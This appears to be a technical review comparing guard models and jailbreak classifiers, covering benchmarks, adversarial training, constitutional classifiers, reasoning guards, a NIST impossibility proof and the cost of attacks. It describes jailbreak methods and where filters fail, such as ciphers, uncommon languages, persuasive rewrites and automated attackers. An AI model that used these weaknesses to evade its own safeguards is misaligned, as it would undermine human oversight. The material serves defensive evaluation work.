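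For jailbreaks, the researchers counted how often the ideal system needed the larger guard under each of eight attack methods. It needed it most often for PAP, in which a language model rewrites the request persuasively, and less often for GCG. They suggest that the small model had seen many GCG examples in training. GCG also keeps the request's original wording, so signs of harm are more obvious than in a persuasive rewrite. The number of test items per attack may differ, so the counts don't show the small model's failure rate on each attack. Every item also included the target model's answer, so the result may not hold for filters that read only the prompt.

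In practice, nobody knows in advance which guard will be right. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to predict when the larger model would correct the smaller one. Across six datasets, its predictions had an average F1 score of 50%, compared with 35% for simply calling the larger model whenever the smaller one was unsure. The smaller model's uncertainty shows only that it may be wrong, not that the larger one would do better. Using the network improved on the 1B model's accuracy while calling the 8B model for only some items, although the results remained well short of the ideal.

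### Base model or training data?

*TRACE* gives the widest comparison of guard models by size. It contains 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a collection that applies ten attack strategies to harmful requests, and the safe ones come from real conversations. Four reasoning models responded to the prompts, and the guard models classified the prompts, the reasoning and the final answers. The table shows F1 scores for guard model families with more than one size, except ShieldGemma.

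| Guard model | Size | Prompts | Encoded prompts only | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48% | 37% | 53% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 73% | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 84% | 2% | 66% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 8B | 91% | 5% | 83% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85% | 2% | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 88% | 25% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 88% | 44% | 76% | 84% |
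| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88% | 46% | 77% | 82% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 88% | 48% | 84% | 86% |

The larger model scores at least as well in every column, but the gains on prompts are small for the two families built on Qwen3. YuFeng-XGuard's score on prompts barely changes between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, while its score on reasoning rises by almost eight points. Reasoning and answers are longer than most prompts, and only part of the text may be harmful, so a larger model has more room to improve detection.

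*TRACE* also reports that guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally beat guards of similar size built on Llama, Gemma or Mistral. The base model may explain part of this, but developers also trained the guards on very different amounts of data. PolyGuard's training set had 1.91 million examples and Qwen3Guard's had 1.19 million, compared with 10,500 for ShieldGemma and about 14,000 for the first Llama Guard. One of the three language models that labelled the benchmark was also a Qwen model, which might favour Qwen-based guards.

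Two comparisons of guards from the same base family suggest that training matters at least as much as the base model's capability. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and Nvidia's Nemotron guard both start from Llama 3.1 and have 8 billion parameters, but Llama Guard scores 73% on prompts and Nemotron scores 86%. That 13-point gap is much wider than the one between Qwen3Guard's smallest and largest versions. PolyGuard 0.5B and the Octopus guard both start from Qwen2.5. Octopus has 14 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on S-Eval, the source of the benchmark's unsafe prompts, yet it scores 83% and PolyGuard 0.5B scores 84%.

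Kang and colleagues' benchmark of written policies supports the same conclusion. Granite Guardian 3B detected more than Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, in domains as different as education and cybersecurity. These guards come from different companies and were trained on different data, so size may still have an effect, but other differences can easily outweigh it.

Training on the right kind of input can matter more than model size. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B further on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and an AI agent's activity log. Its average F1 score on three benchmarks, which covered agent logs and rules supplied with the text, rose from 24% to 69%. The larger Qwen3Guard 4B averaged 29% without this training.

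Pham and colleagues found only "small but consistent gains" over the 0.6B version when they applied their method to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The extra training changed the small model's scores on ordinary prompts by about a point at most. None of these benchmarks measures detection of generated jailbreak prompts, so the small effect of size might not hold for heavily disguised requests, where Sharma and colleagues found a consistent benefit.

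Better training can compensate for a smaller base model, as Sharma and colleagues' filters show. Their first system used filters made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later system used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku with improved training. On the same subject, it let through fewer of a sample of attacks from a large red-teaming exercise, with a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. The attackers had a chance to adapt only to the first system, which favours the newer filters in the comparison of attacks, but the drop in false positives doesn't depend on the attackers.

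### Do stronger generators write harder prompts?

A stronger language model should be able to disguise a request more convincingly, but there is little direct evidence on whether this makes the prompt harder to detect. A fair test would change only the generator and keep the requests, attack method, target and filter the same. Xin and colleagues compared attacks and targets, and Chang and colleagues did much the same, so neither study isolates the generator's effect.

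Waibl and colleagues used several generators, but each wrote a different kind of prompt. An uncensored version of GLM-4.7-Flash wrote the invented scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3.2 translated requests into less common languages. If a tool detects more of one kind than the other, the reason could be the technique rather than the generator.

A detection rate alone could also hide the effect, because a weak generator sometimes loses the harmful request while rewriting it. Suppose a weak generator writes 100 prompts, 70 of which are still harmful, and a filter flags 80% of those 70 and none of the rest. A strong generator writes 100 prompts, 95 of which are still harmful, and the filter flags 60% of those 95 and none of the rest. The detection rates are nearly the same, at 56% and 57%, but the filter missed 14 harmful prompts from the weak generator and 38 from the strong one.

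A more capable generator also helps an attacker only if it doesn't refuse to write the prompt. Waibl and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2 partly because it was permissive enough to translate harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues generated attacks for their training data with a model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse and that outsiders can't normally use. Attackers may have to choose between a capable model that often refuses and a weaker one that complies. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, could narrow this gap. Young cites earlier work in which small models learned to write effective jailbreaks against larger models, although an effective jailbreak isn't necessarily hard for a filter to detect.

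*TRACE* provides some evidence on how the model that wrote a text affects detection, but for answers rather than prompts. It compares answers from Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 score of 62% on the Qwen answers and 51% on the Gemma answers, while Qwen3Guard 8B scored 84% on both, so the better guard was less sensitive to which model had written the text. Neither guard did better on text from its own model family, unlike the Mistral filter that Waibl and colleagues found to be unusually good at detecting prompts from a Mistral generator.

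### When the target understands more than the filter

A disguised request succeeds only if the target model can interpret it and the guard model fails to flag it. Guard models are often much smaller than the models they protect, so the target will be able to interpret some prompts that the guard model can't. These prompts might use a cipher, an uncommon language, or fragments that become harmful only when combined.

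In Xin and colleagues' results for CodeChameleon, the Llama Guard input filter flagged only 39% of the encrypted requests, while the much more capable o3 flagged nearly all of them. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 71% of the requests, so at least 32% got past Llama Guard and drew a harmful answer.

A prompt that the filter misses does little harm if the target model can't read it. But if an operator replaces the target with a more capable model and keeps the old filter, some of those misses may become dangerous, even though the filter's detection rate on a fixed set of prompts would stay the same.

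Larger guards may close part of the gap. On *TRACE's* encoded prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score rose from 2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 44% at 8 billion. But the larger model may have flagged more encoded text without understanding it. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored the same 47% on these prompts, as would happen if both flagged everything.

If ShieldGemma did flag everything, its score also implies that only about 31% of the encoded prompts were labelled unsafe, even though S-Eval built them from harmful requests. The labels came from a majority vote of three language models, some of which may have been unable to decode the text. If so, the benchmark's labels have the same weakness as the filters it tests.

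Using the target model itself as the filter would remove most of the difference in reading ability between filter and target. It would be slower and more expensive than using a small guard model, and it might still misjudge some prompts, because a model that accepts a fictional or professional excuse when it answers a request might accept the same excuse when asked whether the request is harmful.

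A filter can also reject a disguise without decoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to block prompts that try to set up a coded exchange or make the answer's meaning unclear to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. This also helps their output filter, which reads only the answer and could otherwise miss harmful content written in code. Both filters were made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against most unfamiliar attacks. A filter therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the model it protects if its training covers the likely disguises.

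## What raises detection, and is there a limit?

Training a guard model on disguised requests can raise its detection rate on them by tens of percentage points. It also tends to raise false alarms, unless the training data includes harmless requests in the same disguises. Having the guard reason before its verdict improves detection less than the headline results suggest. No method has stopped every attack, and in June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop them all.

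### A public source of training jailbreaks

A guard model will have difficulty recognising jailbreak tactics that are missing from its training data, and the publicly available safety datasets of 2024 contained few. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, prompts in three of those datasets averaged about two tactics each. Prompts from PAIR and TAP averaged between four and five, and jailbreaks that chatbot users wrote averaged more than six.

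The researchers therefore collected tactics from real chat logs. They started with conversations in which OpenAI's moderation API had flagged the prompt or the answer, and kept about 16,850 prompts that also drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these, defined 35 tactics by hand and had GPT-4 look for more. After merging duplicates, they had about 5,700 tactics. A language model then combined several at a time to disguise plain requests.

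The result was WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 prompts with answers. It contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. The disguised harmless requests can keep a guard model from learning to flag every disguised request. The researchers built the set to train chatbots, and found that training on plain and disguised examples together protected them better than training on either kind alone.

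WildTeaming's main advantage as a source of training data is variety. The first successful prompts against Vicuna-7B had an average similarity of 0.72 for WildTeaming, 0.79 for PAIR and 0.97 for AutoDAN, on a scale where near-copies score close to 1. A guard trained only on AutoDAN's prompts would be trained on much the same disguise repeatedly.

But the collection method missed conversations in which the user's jailbreak hid the harm from OpenAI's API in both the prompt and the answer. WildJailbreak may therefore underrepresent the disguises that are hardest for existing filters to detect.

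### Training against a moving attacker

A fixed dataset also becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model and an attacking program, DARWIN-Attack, against each other. DARWIN-Attack disguises requests using a growing library of strategies and adjusts to the verdicts it receives.

The guard, DARWIN-Guard, starts as Qwen3Guard 8B and goes through 20 rounds of training. In each round, the attacker takes plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak and harmless ones from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much. It tries up to 20 times to disguise each request so that the current guard misjudges it. Another model discards rewrites that have changed the task or made a harmless request harmful. The guard then trains on 500 examples, 90% of them harmless. These consist of 25 harmful and 225 harmless requests, each in plain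 and disguised form.

The table compares detection rates for DARWIN-Guard and six other guards. The average covers nine benchmarks, three of which have their own columns.

| Guard model | Average | WildGuardTest | S-Eval | User-shared jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARWIN-Guard | 95.0% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 89.0% | 87.6% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 84.8% | 52.0% | 80.4% |
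| Nemotron | 81.8% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.8% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 80.7% | 73.8% | 56.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.5% | 66.6% | 42.8% | 31.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0% | 41.2% | 27.2% | 33.2% |

The comparison with Qwen3Guard is the most informative because DARWIN-Guard was built by training that model further. The extra training raised the average detection rate by about ten points, but two-fifths of that gain came from S-Eval alone. Qwen3Guard already detected 98% of the plain requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also told Qwen3Guard to choose between only two verdicts, without its usual "controversial" label, which may have affected its score. Only YuFeng-XGuard had a higher detection rate than DARWIN-Guard on S-Eval, and several of its developers also worked on that benchmark.

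DARWIN-Guard passed nearly 100% of the prompts in six sets of ordinary questions on subjects such as school mathematics and general knowledge. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, and 20% of those in JailbreakBench. YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flagged 6% and 41%, respectively. DARWIN-Guard is the best of the group, but flagging one in five harmless prompts on sensitive subjects would still frustrate many users.

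Qi and colleagues then removed the harmless examples from training to see what effect they had. In this table, PIQA is a set of everyday questions about how physical things work.

| Training data | False positives, PIQA | False positives, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.2% | 20% |
| No disguised harmless requests | 18.5% | 41% |
| No harmless requests at all | 41.8% | 75% |

Leaving out the disguised harmless requests raised detection, so a developer who looked only at detection would have preferred the versions that flag far too much. Including these requests even reduced false alarms on PIQA's plain questions.

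To test whether an attacker that changes during training helped, the researchers trained other versions of the guard on the same number of examples. One, trained on a fixed set of generated attacks, averaged 89.6%, about halfway between Qwen3Guard and the full method. Another, trained against an attacker that kept writing new prompts but learned no new strategies, scored up to 92.5%.

They also tested the guard on types of attack excluded from its training. The share it classified as safe fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end. Training on known disguises therefore helps with unfamiliar ones, but the final guard still missed about a quarter of these prompts, even though they weren't revised in response to its classifications.

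### Examples generated from written rules

DARWIN-Guard takes its requests from existing datasets. For their constitutional classifiers, Sharma and colleagues have a language model write the requests too. The training has six steps:

1. The developers write the constitution. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is prohibited.
2. A model without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
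3. Software and language models vary these texts through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
4. A model reads descriptions of known attacks and writes new ones, including long prompts and conversations with several turns.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts and answers, collected from contractors.
6. They fine-tune one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers.

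The answer classifier works while the target model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*, the filter in effect uses the highest estimate so far:

score after token *t* = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

The filter stops the answer as soon as this score exceeds the threshold, so one mistaken high estimate is enough to cut off a harmless answer. It therefore makes sense to train the classifier on the same maximum. But training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest estimate then teaches the model anything. Sharma and colleagues begin with the separate estimates and shift gradually to the maximum, using a weight *ω* that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training:

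training score = (1 − *ω*)*p*ₜ + *ω* max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

Finally, they choose the pair of thresholds that detects the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. On real multi-turn conversations, for example, the filters may add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate.

With these filters, the success rate of generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons fell from 86% to below 5%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was larger on chemistry questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a filter with three different instructions and no special training, did worse on all three measures. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting also raised detection.

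The best evidence of how well the filter resists determined attackers comes from an earlier version. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of their test questions, and estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant got answers with comparable detail to six. One reported method initially seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer.

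About 14% of a sample of these attacks succeeded when the target model's own refusals were the only defense. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version was practical to run, but its rate of under 5% was measured only on fixed sets of attacks. Both versions also covered a narrow field, where prohibited content is easier to define than in fraud or harassment.

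### Reasoning before the verdict

Most guard models output a verdict immediately. A guard model that first writes out what the user seems to want might detect when a story or a professional pretext disguises a harmful request.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reason before giving a verdict. They had GPT-4o write the reasoning that leads to the correct label for each of about 127,000 examples, which produced 460,000 reasoning steps. After training on these, the model answered each example several times. Examples that received both right and wrong answers are near its decision boundary, so the researchers used them to train it further to prefer the right answers, with extra weight on examples it usually got wrong.

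The table shows F1 scores on prompts. WildGuardTest, one of the six benchmarks in the average, includes disguised requests.

| Model | Average of six benchmarks | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason | 78.0% | 82.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 88.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.5% | 76.2% |

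GuardReasoner beats Llama Guard 3 by a wide margin, but reasoning may not be the main cause. About 68% of its training examples came from WildGuard's training data, and on WildGuardTest it scores almost the same as WildGuard, which doesn't reason. It also stopped only slightly more attacks than WildGuard in Wang and colleagues' tests. Asking general models to reason raised GPT-4o's average by eight points but GPT-4's by only 0.3.

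A smaller study separates the effects of reasoning and training more clearly. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on 1,000 examples to write a short analysis of the prompt before giving its verdict. They also trained a version on the same examples with only the labels. The next table shows the results on the disguised prompts in WildGuardTest, with false-positive rates calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

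| Version of Llama Guard 3 8B | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 7% |
| Trained on labels only | 85% | 17% |
| Trained on analyses and labels | 92% | 28% |

Training on labels alone produced most of the gain. Telling the original model to analyse the prompt, without any training, slightly lowered its detection rate to 49%.

The remaining seven points could come from the guard being stricter. Under the bell-curve formula used earlier to compare models of different sizes, the version trained on labels would also detect about 92% if its false-positive rate were 28%. The original would detect about 82% at that rate, so the training improved the guard's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

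Lin and colleagues argue that the analyses did not simply change the guard's overall strictness, because they made it flag plain prompts less readily and disguised prompts more readily. This shows that the guard treats the two kinds differently, but it is also consistent with the guard having become more likely to flag disguised prompts in general, whether or not the request inside is harmful. Many of its new false alarms were role-plays or questions about security.

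The original guard detected 90% of 282 generated and template jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, while the version with analyses detected 98% and the version with only labels detected 100%. The full method helped most on PAIR prompts, raising detection from 76% to 95%. All the versions still missed 78 harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, mostly about private information and social stereotypes. Lin and colleagues attribute these misses to a shortage of such examples in training, which reasoning didn't overcome.

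The analysis adds about 50 to 100 tokens per prompt. That is short compared with a chatbot's full answer, but a guard's verdict is normally only a few tokens, so the guard has to generate many times more text before the target model can start. An operator could avoid this delay by training the guard on labels only, with little or no loss of accuracy on these tests.

### What the NIST proof establishes

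All these guards still miss some prompts. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026) that a perfect guard is impossible. He bases his argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which established that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

Vassilev's proof, released as a preprint in 2025, assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. A policy that forbids one prompt then forbids infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. The proof also assumes a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

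Now choose a number *n*. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ computer programs of *n* bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are forbidden, some forbidden prompt *x* can be produced only by a program longer than *n* bits. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for some *x*. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof. Apart from a fixed amount of code, *c*, this program only needs to store the number *n*:

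program length ≈ log₂ *n* + *c*

For large *n*, this is less than *n*. The program would therefore output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true.

The unprovable statement is about the length of a program, not about whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev takes a further step in inferring from it that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. A moderation tool only has to flag the right prompts, not prove anything. A filter that flags every prompt catches all the harmful ones, so the conclusion can hold only for filters that let harmless prompts through, and the proof doesn't use that condition.

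Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect filter. He points out that nobody could build this list because there are far too many strings to test. That obstacle, together with the ambiguity of ordinary language, is a more convincing reason to expect misses than the theorem itself.

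### Making attacks too expensive

Even if every filter has a gap, an operator needs to know how hard that gap is to find, because the theorem would hold both for a filter that misses half of all attacks and for one that misses one in a trillion. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to get past a filter, and NIST's announcement describes his practical aim as reaching a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

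A simple calculation shows what this requires. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The attack is worth making only if the answer's value to the attacker, *v*, is greater than the expected cost:

*v* > *c* / *p*

Cutting *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 86% to 5%, as in Sharma and colleagues' test, raises the average number of attempts needed for a success from about 1.2 to 20. At one cent per attempt, a success would then cost the attacker an average of 20 cents, which would deter almost nobody. To deter someone who values the answer at $100, the operator would have to cut *p* below one in 10,000 or make each attempt more expensive, for instance by suspending accounts.

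Current guard models are far from that. Qwen3Guard flagged 98% of HarmBench's plain requests, but DARWIN-Attack got a version of 99.7% of them past the guard when allowed up to 60 attempts per request. It needed 2.7 attempts on average, and 3.7 against YuFeng-XGuard. The older method TAP succeeded against Qwen3Guard on 59% of requests and averaged 42 attempts, counting failures as 60. These figures exclude the work of building the attacker, and the prompts only had to get past the guard, without also getting a target model to answer.

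Updating a guard makes it harder for an unchanged attacker to succeed. Qi and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and the guard at several stages of training and tested them against each other. Later guards were better at resisting earlier attackers, but an attacker from a later stage beat an early guard on 84% of requests. An operator who stops updating a guard would be similarly exposed to newer attackers.

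Some harmful projects also require many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a rate based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all *N* of them is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. However, the same disguise may work on several questions, so the steps are unlikely to be independent and the real chance could be much higher.
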